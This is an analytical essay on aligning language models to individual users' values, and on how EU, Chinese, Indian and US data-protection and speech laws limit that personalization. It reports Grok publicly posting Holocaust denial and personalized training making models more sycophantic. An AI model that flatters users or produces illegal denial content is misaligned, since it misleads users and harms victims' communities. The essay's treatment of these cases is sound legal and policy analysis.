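# Aligning AI to Individual Users Under Different National Speech Laws

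## What it means to align a model to one person, and where speech law applies

A large language model is a program that writes text roughly one word at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. After its first training, a model imitates the text it was trained on, both good and bad, so developers adjust it until its answers fit human values, goals or preferences. This adjustment is called alignment. Developers have mostly aligned each model once, to one pooled set of preferences, so every user gets the same defaults. Individual-level alignment, or personalization, adapts the model's behavior to one user's values, preferences or knowledge.

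National speech laws limit how far a model can be aligned to one person. They forbid certain statements regardless of the user's beliefs, and the European Union, China, India and the United States forbid different ones. A provider (the company that offers a model or an application built on it) can therefore know exactly what a user would like to read but have a legal duty not to generate it.

### Values, style and knowledge

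*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) defines a personalized model as one that learns from an individual's feedback to fit that person's values, preferences or contextual knowledge. Value personalization follows the user's ideology or moral outlook. Preference personalization is narrower and concerns style: how long, formal or technical an answer is. In knowledge personalization, the system stores facts about the user and uses them later.

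Two examples from Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, show the difference between style and values. In the first, two people ask about gene editing and get much the same information in different styles. One gets clinical figures and a note on uncertainty, and the other gets a comparison with a smart eraser that fixes mistakes in a recipe. In the second, two other people ask what happens after death and get answers that differ in substance. One reads that brain activity and organ functions cease, and the other reads that Jesus has prepared a place for believers.

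Speech law matters mainly for this last kind of change. Making a lawful text shorter or more formal will rarely make it unlawful, but changing what it asserts easily can. The categories sometimes overlap. Satire, for example, is both a tone and a stance toward its target. Knowing a user's country can improve an answer (a legal assistant needs it), but the country also helps determine which law governs that answer.

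The revised version of the Oxford work, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, puts the idea in mathematical form. An ordinary language model gives each possible next word $w_t$ a probability that depends on the words before it, $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$. A personalized model also conditions on the user:

$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$$

where $U_i$ stands for user $i$. Two people can type the same question and get different answers. The authors separate this from shopping around for a ready-made model that already suits one's community, which they compare to buying a suit off the rack instead of having a tailor make one. They also decline to assume that a person would, on reflection, endorse what a personalized model gives them.

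Localization adapts a model to a country's language, law or culture, but not necessarily to the person using it. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, Hou and Green (2023) distinguish individual, organizational, national and global levels of alignment, and argue that values at each level affect the others. In this framework, a speech law belongs to the national level and a user's stored opinions belong to the individual level.

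### How products do it now

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *PRISM-X* that deployed systems typically personalize by inserting information about the user into the system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's own message. Every user gets the same model with a different system prompt.

Custom instructions are the simplest source of that text. The user writes once what the system should know and how it should answer, and the instructions then apply to new conversations. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) suggests entering a job role, a preferred tone or a wish for tables. Claude has similar settings, which Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* divides into account-wide instructions, instructions for one project, and styles. Users can enter their political beliefs in these settings as easily as their formatting preferences.

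Memory collects information without the user having to write it out. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct a summary, but it may omit details, and the sources listed under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. In June, Caswell (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that the newest version also records things the user never typed. This fits the broad definition in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which includes adaptation to information that a system only infers about a person. For example, a user who has never mentioned religion may get an answer that assumes they have one.

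Some evidence suggests that users explicitly request few of the memories ChatGPT stores about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analyzed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries donated by people who had requested their own data under European data protection law. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something. The researchers identified requests by trigger words such as "remember" and "save", so they probably missed a few, but not enough to change the result much. About 52% of entries recorded something psychological, a category that includes beliefs and values, and 7% held data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, most often about health. These two shares are less certain because an OpenAI model sorted the entries, and on the legal categories it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on average.

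Providers can also learn from choices. In preference learning, users rate or rank answers and developers train the model toward the ones that people liked. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained a small open model on ratings that people had given two years earlier, and had it learn a separate set of numbers for each person. They then brought back 530 of those people, from 52 countries, for blind conversations with four models:

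- the personally trained model;
- a model trained on everybody's ratings pooled together;
- a model with a description of the user in its prompt;
- a generic model.

Participants preferred both trained models to the prompted and generic ones. But individual training added only a marginal gain over pooled training, which somewhat weakens the case for it. Training also made the models more sycophantic (readier to agree with the user), and people rewarded this in the short run.

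More data may help. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, built a dataset of over 1.3 million personalized preference examples and reported an average accuracy gain of about 17% across four benchmarks. *PRISM-X* still gives more direct evidence of whether people like what a model has learned about them, because those same people did the judging.

How a model is personalized affects what anyone can check afterwards. If a system prompt states that the user believes the Holocaust is a hoax, the provider can find that sentence by searching for it. A model that has learned the same leaning from ratings stores it as numbers, which a reviewer can't simply read. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) predicts that products will combine the two methods, using prompts for immediate context and training for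 stable long-term preferences. Political and religious convictions are some of the most stable preferences, so they would be among the first to move out of readable text.

### Three tiers of control

Kirk and colleagues argued in 2023 that a user may reasonably want a rude or sarcastic model, but that a racist or extremist one would risk serious harm to other people. They proposed a three-tier hierarchy for deciding how far a model may follow its user, and specified who acts at each tier.

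Tier one consists of immutable restrictions on answers that are "very likely to be illegal at the national or supra-national level". The paper's examples are terrorist content, written child sexual abuse material, and language that threatens physical violence or sexual assault. The model provider, the company that makes the underlying model available, must put these restrictions in place. They are legal limits that neither the provider nor the user may waive.

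Tier two holds optional restrictions and requirements that a company adopts because of its own values and preferences. Restrictions cover what the application should not do, and requirements cover what it should do, such as keeping to a house style or presenting several viewpoints on whether to legalize cannabis. These company limits can come from the model provider or from the application provider, which is the company that builds a product on the model. Sometimes one company plays both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

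In tier three, the user decides what kinds of answers to receive, within the limits set by the law and the companies.

No lower tier can override a higher one. If the model provider blocks bomb-making advice at tier one, an application provider cannot allow it and a user cannot get it through personalization. Under the proposal, the response should also match the tier. The model should mostly refuse requests that hit a legal limit, while a company limit might call for a warning, an educational message or an offer of support. Because restrictions apply to every tier below, a single decision by the maker of a popular model affects every application built on it.

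The 2024 version keeps this order under different names. The law supplies "formal regulatory bounds" and companies add "discretionary organisational bounds", which differ from one company to the next: one developer might allow far-right or far-left personalization where another permits only centrist positions. Whatever is technically possible, legally permitted and acceptable to the company forms the "zone of personalised alignment", where users are free to adapt the model. In set notation, which the authors do not use, a user in country $j$ who relies on provider $k$ has the zone

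$$Z_{jk} = C \cap L_j \cap O_k$$

with $C$ for the answers the model is capable of giving, $L_j$ for those that are lawful in the country and $O_k$ for those the provider allows.

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual technical statement of personalization, which is to find, for each user $u$, the policy $\pi_u$ (the model's way of answering) that earns the highest expected reward $r(x, y, u)$, where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer and $r$ a measure of how well the answer satisfies that user. This formula doesn't rule out any answer. The three tiers add a constraint, so that the reward is maximized only over answers inside $Z_{jk}$. A user's preferences therefore can't outweigh a legal limit, however strong they are.

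Guan and colleagues also place helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness above the user's preferences, and they treat these values as universal. $L_j$ differs from them because it depends on the country. An answer can be helpful, honest and harmless by a developer's standards and still break the law somewhere.

Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the specific restrictions in tier one would depend on the jurisdiction, but elsewhere in the paper they describe tier one as stable through time and applying across all users. Both statements can be true only if a provider keeps a separate list for each country or adopts one list strict enough for all of them, and they do not say which. Their examples obscure the problem, because few countries tolerate child abuse material or terrorist threats. Genocide denial or mockery of a prophet would have made it clearer, since only some countries prohibit them.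 Tier one also contains only prohibitions, so it has no obvious place for a law that requires providers to promote certain values, as some Chinese rules do.

The paper also acknowledges that it does not fully specify the principles for assigning a restriction to one tier or another. Content that already violates the law of the operating jurisdiction clearly belongs in tier one, but beyond that the paper leaves companies to work out their own bounds. It compares the difficulty to early drafts of Britain's Online Safety Bill, which treated illegal content separately from content that was legal but harmful.

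Oversight is the other large gap. A personalized system keeps adapting to feedback and behaves differently for each user, so an auditor who tests it from a blank account learns little about what it will write for somebody with three years of stored conversations. The authors hoped that fixed constraints in tier one would help, but conceded that monitoring could still become harder as behavior shifts. They also assumed that providers would act in good faith or that regulators would make them do so. Openly released models weaken that assumption, since anyone with enough skill and computing power can host one without the restrictions.

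### Four legal questions

The tiers are a policy proposal, which would make the model provider responsible for enforcing tier one. A statute may instead put that duty on the application provider, the user or a platform that later carries the text. Whether a tailored answer is lawful usually depends on four questions, which different bodies of law address separately.

Data protection law governs whether the provider may use this data about the user, a question that arises before the model writes anything. Even a harmless answer can rely on unlawful use of data about someone's religion or politics.

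Tier one concerns whether the content is illegal. That depends on the country and often on details such as the speaker's intent, the likely effect of the words, or their target.

**Who counts as the author?** The user asked for the text, the model composed it, and the provider built and tuned the model. Many countries treat intermediaries, services that carry or store other people's information, more leniently than authors, often through a safe harbor that shields them from liability if they meet set conditions. Chatbots don't fit this category well. Dash and colleagues point out that traditional platforms mediate between creators and consumers, whereas a conversational system takes an active part in the exchange. Personalization probably makes chatbots even harder to classify as intermediaries. A provider can argue that the words are the user's when the user dictates every claim, but that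 argument is weaker if the system added a slant based on a profile it compiled itself.

Some speech offenses require that a statement reach many members of the public, and a private chat may not meet that requirement. That can change quickly if the user posts the text or shares the whole conversation through a link. OpenAI notes that shared links leave out the memory sources behind an answer, so a later reader sees the text without the list of personal information that helped shape it.

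### Three test requests

Three hypothetical requests make it easier to compare countries. In each, the requested answer fits the user's stored values, so a system that only maximized that user's satisfaction would write it.

A user's custom instructions say that the accepted history of the Nazi genocide is invented and that answers should omit mainstream caveats. The user asks for an essay arguing that the Holocaust did not happen. The essay would make a false claim about history and attack the memory of the victims, and a provider might refuse to write it on grounds of honesty alone, wherever the user lives.

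Over months of chats, a model's memory feature has recorded that a user supports independence for Taiwan. The user now asks for an essay making the most persuasive case for it, with no space for the other side. Because this is advocacy on a disputed political question, a company that requires several viewpoints on contentious topics would alter the essay even in a country where the law allows it.

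In the religious satire case, the user asks for a comic sketch that mocks a figure whom a major religion reveres. The user has never stated a view on religion, but the system has inferred an unbeliever's taste from their consistently high ratings of irreverent jokes. Any offense here depends heavily on the sketch's tone and on who might read it.

In the basic version of each request, an adult types it into a private chat and keeps the result private. In the public version, the same user posts the result under their own name an hour later.

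## Whether a provider may collect and use a person's values

In the Taiwan and religious satire requests, the system has stored information about the user's beliefs. Some countries give special protection to data about political opinions or religious beliefs. A provider can therefore break the law by storing this information, even if the system never uses it in an answer.

### Stated and inferred beliefs in the European Union

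Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits processing data "revealing" political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, among other things, unless an exception applies. Processing includes storage. According to Barczentewicz in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2*, the two exceptions likely to matter to a business are consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Consent must be explicit and given for specified purposes. The provider also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6, as the law firm Matheson points out in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*.

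A stated belief is the simpler case. Someone who writes "I am a Catholic" in a private chat has revealed a religion but hasn't made it public. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), held in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority that people who type information into a website or click "Like" make it public only if they have explicitly chosen beforehand to show it to an unlimited number of people. The court also held that companies can justify processing data as necessary for a contract only if the processing is objectively indispensable to that contract. Meeting that test wouldn't be enough for a memory feature that stores a user's religion, because Article 9 has no general exception for performing a contract.

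The remaining option is explicit consent. Custom instructions come fairly close, since the user fills in a box meant to shape later answers. Automatic memory is harder to justify. Dash and colleagues found that users explicitly request few of the memories ChatGPT stores. Users also may not realize that a general switch labeled "memory" covers their religion. The court was ruling on a social network, so applying its tests to chatbots is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

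Inferred beliefs get the same protection. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an authority published the declarations online with the names of spouses and partners. Readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from those names. The CJEU held in 2022 that data which reveal sensitive information indirectly, through comparison or deduction, fall under Article 9. The Meta judgment applied this to browsing histories and added that it doesn't matter whether the deduction is correct or whether the company wanted to make it. Europrivacy reports that Norway's regulator took a similar view of advertising data, treating the bare fact that someone uses the dating app Grindr as data about sexual orientation.

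On this broad reading, Article 9 could cover almost any long chat history, because a single question about fasting during Ramadan may reveal a user's faith. The European Commission has proposed an exception for sensitive data that turn up incidentally when a company develops or runs an AI system. EU data protection authorities asked for clarity about the exception's scope in February 2026, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* reported that, as of June, Parliament and Council had not begun negotiating the GDPR changes. Even if the exception passes, it would probably help a provider whose logs happen to contain a user's religion more than one whose memory feature deliberately adds it to the prompt.

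Article 9 also makes speech law harder to enforce. A provider that searches custom instructions for Holocaust denial is processing data about political opinions, so it needs an exception to run the search.

Profiling is a separate concept, which Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", such as preferences, interests or behavior. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that an evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgment. On that reading, a system that deduces unbelief from joke ratings is clearly profiling, but one that stores a declared religion and repeats it to the model may not be. The GDPR does not ban profiling as such. Its strictest rules on automation apply to decisions with legal or similarly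 significant effects, and a chatbot's essay will rarely be such a decision.

### The profiling paradox

The EU's AI Act borrows this definition of profiling and attaches heavier consequences to it. The Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and elections, and treats systems intended for those uses as high-risk. Their providers must assess risks, keep technical documentation and register the system. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. A listed system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

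Nannini (2025), in *From Categorical to Contextual*, calls the result a "profiling paradox" because helpful personalization in a sensitive area may carry the same burdens as harmful manipulation. A job site that shows people openings they would never have found gets the same classification as one that reinforces discriminatory hiring. A teaching platform can't detect that a student is struggling with mathematics without evaluating that student. Nannini traces the problem to the definition of profiling, which legislators wrote broadly to give people rights over their data, not to measure danger. Nannini also argues that compliance costs favor large companies and that the rule rewards opaque systems that avoid profiling over transparent ones that personalize.

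The complaint about breadth is fair, but the paradox applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The Act bans some harmful manipulation but allows high-risk systems, so it treats manipulative systems and high-risk ones alike only where the manipulation falls short of the ban. Profiling also doesn't make a system high-risk by itself. A music recommender, one of Nannini's examples, profiles its listeners but isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A chatbot's answer about abortion isn't on it either.

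The profiling rule also changes the outcome in few cases. According to the European Commission, a system that scores or ranks the data for a decision is not performing a narrow procedural task, and Nannini concedes that recommenders usually do more than such a task. Most job-matching systems would therefore stay high-risk even without the profiling rule. The rule matters only for a system that meets one of the four conditions and also profiles someone. The Commission's example is a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's recruitment decisions but also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

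Value personalization comes closest to the list in elections. Under the European Commission's draft, an AI system that matches a voter's values to a party is high-risk, and so is a chatbot that political actors use to win support for a candidate or policy. A neutral chatbot that explains where and when to vote is not. An ordinary assistant that remembers its user's politics isn't built to influence votes, but its marketing could make it high-risk. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts it. A memory feature that profiles users would then disqualify the whole system from the exemption, which is probably the most realistic way for the paradox to affect chatbots.

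Nannini's remedy is a "graduated influence" doctrine. Article 6(3) speaks of systems that pose no "significant risk", and courts would interpret those words by weighing four factors:

- how much a recommendation determines the final decision;
- how easily the person can reverse the outcome;
- whether the person can understand and correct the system's picture of their preferences;
- how much control the person keeps, including access to alternatives.

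Strength on one factor could offset weakness on another, and each factor's weight would vary by field. A university course recommender might not be classified as high-risk, because students can consult the full catalog, ignore the suggestions and change courses later. Software that filters job applications before any human reads them would be classified as high-risk.

As an interpretation of the Act, this argument conflicts with the text. A listed system that profiles people is *always* high-risk, so a court would have no reason to weigh its influence. The Commission's draft guidelines also reject any separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) reads the draft the same way. The compliance company Modulos reads it as presuming that systems that track a learner's progress do profile, which would make the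 course recommender harder to exempt. However, the draft is not binding, and the CJEU has the final word.

Nannini's paper also suggests that courts could read "profiling" to exclude systems that merely carry out a user's explicit choices. This looks more promising because it fits the Commission's insistence on evaluation, and it would favor custom instructions over inferred memories. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the June vote to postpone parts of the Act. The duties for these listed systems now start on December 2, 2027, which leaves some time to settle the matter.

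The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, would go much further. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* argues that governments should regulate harmful outcomes and leave memory and inference alone. It warns that constant permission prompts make tools tiresome, and notes that some personalized services have reached Europe late or in reduced form. These drawbacks are real, but there is a reason to require consent at the start when beliefs are involved. The harm can be hard to see afterwards, since a user who gets a slanted answer has no unslanted one to compare it with.

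### China, India and the United States

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, classifies religious belief as sensitive personal information. A company may process it only if it has a specific purpose and sufficient need, and applies strict safeguards. If the company relies on consent, the consent must be separate from agreement to the general terms. The company must also assess the impact beforehand and tell the person why it needs the information and how the processing affects them.

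The law's open-ended definition covers information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property, though it does not name political opinions. A record that a user in mainland China supports Taiwan's independence seems to fit it well. The law protects users mainly against companies, because it lets state bodies process personal information for their statutory duties. Separate Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and humanlike AI add further requirements.

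India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 treats all personal data alike, including data about beliefs, although a 2019 bill would have listed religious and political belief as sensitive. Consent under the Act must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only data necessary for the stated purpose. A company may also use data that people provide voluntarily for a specified purpose, unless they object.

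Most of this is not yet in force. Under the government's timetable, published with the rules in November 2025, the provisions setting up the Data Protection Board took effect at once, and those on registering consent managers (services through which people manage their permissions) followed after a year. The main duties on companies begin in May 2027. Until then, India's 2011 rules protect a short list of sensitive data, such as passwords, health and sexual orientation, but not religion or politics.

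The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so the rules depend largely on the state. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, a conversation with a chatbot almost always counts as personal information under state privacy laws, and the memories and system prompts that a provider derives from it probably do too. Many of these laws treat religious belief as sensitive and require opt-in consent. Most state definitions of sensitive data omit political opinion, as does the forum's list of examples. Rules on profiling typically apply only when an evaluation has serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan.

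The states also restrict the use of sensitive data in different ways. Virginia requires companies to get consent before processing data that reveals religious belief. Maryland allows such processing only where it is strictly necessary for a product the consumer has requested. California lets people limit a company's use of their sensitive data, but only if the company handles it to infer characteristics about them. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can act against a company that misdescribes what it does with user data, wherever the user lives.

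### A religion mentioned once

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for Good Friday recipes and mentions being Catholic. The system saves the user's religion. Months later, the user asks whether abortion should be legal. The system assumes that a Catholic will oppose legal abortion and tailors its answer to that view. The table shows how each regime treats saving the religion, assuming the view and tailoring the answer.

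| | Collection: saving "Catholic" | Inference: "opposes abortion" | Use: shaping the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Explicit consent to keeping the belief for personalization | Explicit consent again, even if the guess is wrong; probably profiling | The consent must cover this purpose, and recipes are a different one |
| China | Separate consent, a specific purpose and a prior impact assessment | Separate consent if the guess reveals religion or could easily cause harm | New consent if the purpose has changed |
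| India, from May 2027 | Ordinary consent, or voluntary provision for the recipes | No special rule for beliefs; the purpose must cover it | Fresh consent, unless the original notice covered such answers |
| United States | Opt-in consent in many states, a right to limit use in California, no general rule in others | Depends on whether the state's definition reaches inferences and political views | Few profiling rules apply; the provider must keep its own promises |

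Inferring that a Catholic user opposes legal abortion is the weakest step, because many Catholics support it. The user never stated the view that shapes the answer, and may never learn that the system assumed it. If the question mentions that the user is pregnant, the EU's rules on health data also apply, and Washington State's consumer health privacy law covers reproductive care and inferences about it.

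Providers can avoid much of this through design. Spain's data protection authority recommends dividing an AI agent's memory into compartments, limiting how long it keeps information and cleaning what it stores, according to Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective*. If an agent saved a user's religion to suggest recipes, it would then use that information only for recipes. The user could still ask for a Catholic perspective on abortion in the question itself, and the provider would not need to remember it. In the EU, even that brief use counts as processing a religious belief, but the user has at least stated the purpose.

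## The European Union: national speech offenses and the Digital Services Act

Consent may let a provider store a user's beliefs, but an answer that fits those beliefs may still be illegal. In the European Union, answers are subject to both national criminal law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation that has applied in full since February 2024. Each member state's criminal law determines most of what people may not say, and the DSA determines what online services must do about illegal speech.

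Article 3(h) of the DSA defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, provided that the national law is compatible with EU law. The DSA has no list of forbidden statements. In its explainer, which appears in Kurzy.cz's *Digital Services Act (Questions and Answers)*, the Commission answers "no" to the question of whether the act defines what is illegal online.

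EU law sets a minimum for Holocaust denial. A 2008 framework decision requires member states to punish people who publicly deny the Nazi genocide in a way likely to incite violence or hatred. Governments can go further, so a provider may face up to 27 versions of the offense.

### Holocaust denial in a private chat

Section 130(3) of Germany's Criminal Code makes it a crime to approve of, deny or downplay the Nazi genocide publicly or in a meeting, in a way that could disturb the public peace. The maximum penalty is five years in prison (*German Criminal Code Section 130*, 2018). The public peace condition gives deniers little protection. In *1 BvR 673/18*, Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, let a conviction stand. It treated the denial of Auschwitz as a proven false statement of fact and held that denying Nazi crimes is itself a sign of danger to the public peace.

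The code exempts material used for purposes such as teaching, research, art or news reporting. A history teacher who wants an example of denialist rhetoric to analyze in class is therefore in a different position from the user in the first test request, who believes the claim and wants the caveats removed. A stored profile could help a model distinguish these users, although anyone can claim to teach history in their custom instructions.

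Article 24 bis of France's 1881 press law punishes contesting crimes against humanity, as the Nuremberg tribunal's charter defines them, with up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the article in *Décision n° 2015-512 QPC* (2016). Prosecutors don't have to show a danger to the public peace. But the article covers only denial by the means listed in Article 23 of the same law, such as speeches in public places, published writing and electronic communication to the public.

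The table applies both offenses to variations on the first test request. The entries are inferences from the wording of the laws, not rulings.

| | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| An adult keeps the essay in a private chat | Probably no offense, because nothing is public | Probably outside Article 24 bis, for the same reason |
| The user is 17 | Making the text available online to one minor can be enough | The user's age makes no difference under Article 24 bis |
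| The user posts the essay an hour later | The user probably commits the offense | The user probably commits the offense |
| A chatbot posts the denial itself, as a public reply | The statement is public, but it is unclear who is responsible | The same, and Paris prosecutors are investigating such a case |

A prosecutor could argue that an answer is a public statement even if only one person sees it, because the provider offers its model to everyone, and thousands of people who type the same request will get much the same essay. Someone who hands out leaflets one at a time is still spreading them. Personalization weakens this argument a little, because each reader gets a different text, but every version would contain the same denial. The argument is still weak when applied to a single essay that one adult requested and kept.

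The DSA uses its own test of publicity to decide what counts as an online platform. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) applies this test to ChatGPT. Information is public if the service's users in general can easily access it without needing anyone's approval, whether or not they do. Ordinary chats fail this test, and so do conversations shared through a link, as long as ChatGPT has no public gallery where strangers can find them. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions, usually pass because their makers can list them in a searchable directory. The national offenses don't have to follow this definition, but publishing a "revisionist historian" GPT in that directory would be much easier to prosecute than putting the same instructions in one's own settings.

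German law also covers some conduct before publication. Section 130(2) applies to people who produce, obtain or supply prohibited material in order to spread it or help someone else spread it, and a later subsection extends this to Holocaust denial. The user who plans to post the essay may therefore commit an offense by requesting it. The provider's liability depends on intent. A memory entry recording that the user runs a denialist website would show what the essay is for, but it doesn't prove that any employee knew this. German criminal law punishes only individuals, although authorities can fine a company for offenses by its managers.

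The same subsection contains the rule about minors, under which the offense applies even without a wider audience. Personalization could help a provider comply with this rule, because a system that estimates a user's age from past chats can be stricter with someone who is probably 16. A provider that has such an estimate and ignores it will find it harder to claim it didn't know the user was a minor.

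*Amendement n° CL43* (Yadan, Gouffier Valente and colleagues, 2024) proposed a separate French offense of non-public denial, with a €3,750 fine, and a National Assembly committee adopted it in February 2024. Lawmakers would have had little reason to propose this if Article 24 bis already covered private denial. If such an offense became law, a provider could no longer rely on the privacy of the chat as a defense.

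The other two test requests are easier. An essay in favor of Taiwan's independence breaks neither German nor French speech law, even if the user publishes it. Germany has an offense of insulting religious beliefs, but it too applies only to public insults that could disturb the public peace, so it would not cover a comic sketch in a private chat. France has no general offense of blasphemy.

### Who is the author?

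Article 6 of the DSA is the EU's safe harbor for hosting. A company that stores information at a user's request is not liable for it unless the company knows that it is illegal and fails to act quickly to remove it. The exemption covers information "provided by" a user. Whether a chatbot's answer fits that description is disputed.

Storing a user's prompts fits the DSA's definition of hosting reasonably well. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that people implicitly ask ChatGPT to store their prompts, because it can't continue a conversation without them. Custom GPTs are a clearer case, since their makers deliberately upload instructions and files for others to use. If somebody publishes a custom GPT whose instructions call the Holocaust a hoax, OpenAI could probably rely on Article 6 to avoid liability for those instructions until it learned about them.

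A model's answers are harder to fit under the DSA's liability exemption for hosting. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023, in a paper that Lorente and Gardhouse discuss, that users request text from a model but don't provide it. They relied on a 2011 judgment in which the CJEU held that eBay could lose its exemption if it stopped being neutral, for example by promoting sellers' offers. Writing text is a larger intervention than promoting it. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this argument for the outputs themselves, although they want the DSA to cover ChatGPT. Recital 18 of the DSA also supports the argument, because it denies the exemption for information that comes from the provider itself.

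A provider still has some arguments even when the user has not dictated every claim. ChatGPT stores finished answers in the user's history, much as a cloud service stores documents. If the Commission regards a generated answer as a kind of search result, OpenAI might also claim the neutrality of a search engine. Marco Bassini, a law scholar at Tilburg University, considers this possibility in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published by Il Sole 24 Ore. He sees a fine line between compiling other people's content and editorial work, and notes that most generated text seems to come from the provider's own system.

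Even a successful comparison with search engines might not help much, because the DSA doesn't specify which liability exemption search engines get. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed giving them the exemption for caching (making temporary copies to speed up transmission), but the final law did not include that proposal.

Article 6's exemption seems best read as not covering generated text, especially when the system has added its own slant. A Hamburg court reached a compatible result in September 2025, when it attributed to xAI a false statement that the company's chatbot Grok had posted about the campaign group Campact, and issued an interim order against the company. But the dispute was about reputation, and an interim order from a regional court doesn't settle the meaning of Article 6 for the EU.

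Losing the exemption only removes a defense. To convict the provider, a prosecutor must still prove every element of the national offense, including publicity and intent.

### The French inquiry into Grok

French prosecutors already have a case involving a Grok statement that was clearly public. xAI built Grok into X, Elon Musk's social network, where it can reply to users in public. In November 2025 it posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. In fact, the Nazis murdered more than a million people at the camp. Two days later the post was still online and had a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*.

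The Paris prosecutor's office added the post to an investigation of X it had opened in January 2025 over suspected manipulation of the platform's algorithms. It also promised to analyze how Grok works, according to the European Jewish Congress' *French authorities probing Grok AI over "Holocaust-denying comments"*. Grok later posted that its reply had been wrong and cited evidence of the murders. X added no clarification of its own, according to Newsday.

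On February 3, 2026, French police searched X's Paris office with help from Europol, the EU's police agency (Berry, 2026, *France*). Prosecutors summoned Musk to a voluntary interview on April 20, but he did not attend. *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026) lists denial of crimes against humanity among the suspected offenses, along with others involving matters such as sexual deepfakes. X had by then restricted some of Grok's image tools over the deepfakes. X denies wrongdoing, and Musk has called the investigation politically motivated. The prosecutor's office said in April that it would continue the investigation whether or not the people it had summoned appeared.

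Prosecutors may struggle to identify a defendant. Under the press law in force when they began investigating the post, a company could not be criminally liable for this offense, so they had to look for a responsible person. The model isn't one, the user who prompted the reply may have asked an innocent question, and an executive may never have seen the post. *Projet de loi de cohésion républicaine* (Lecornu, 2026), a bill that the French prime minister presented to the Senate on July 9, would make companies criminally liable under Article 24 bis. It would also replace "contested" with "denied, minimized or trivialized in an outrageous way" and give hosting services 24 hours to remove manifest denial after an official request. A company that missed the deadline could be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

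New criminal provisions can't apply to a post from 2025. For later posts, corporate liability would make it much easier to find a culprit, but it would not settle whose intent counts when an AI system writes the post.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

While criminal law deals with particular statements, the DSA also regulates how the largest services are designed, and these design rules affect personalization most directly. As Peers (2026) explains, the DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population use each month (the threshold is 45 million users), and the Commission both designates these services and enforces the rules against them.

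On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE). It is the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI had reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. The Commission now lists 159.1 million, compared with 119 million for Microsoft's Bing and 364 million for Google Search. The companies reported these figures themselves. As of November 6, the Commission had not published its designation decision.

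The additional duties start four months after the Commission notified OpenAI, but reports give different dates. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December. The European Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, gives the deadline as "by January 2027". The DSA's general obligations for search engines already apply to ChatGPT.

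It is less clear which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers. Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts, "including by searching the web". But many personalized answers involve no search. For example, a model can write the Holocaust denial essay using only its training data and the user's custom instructions.

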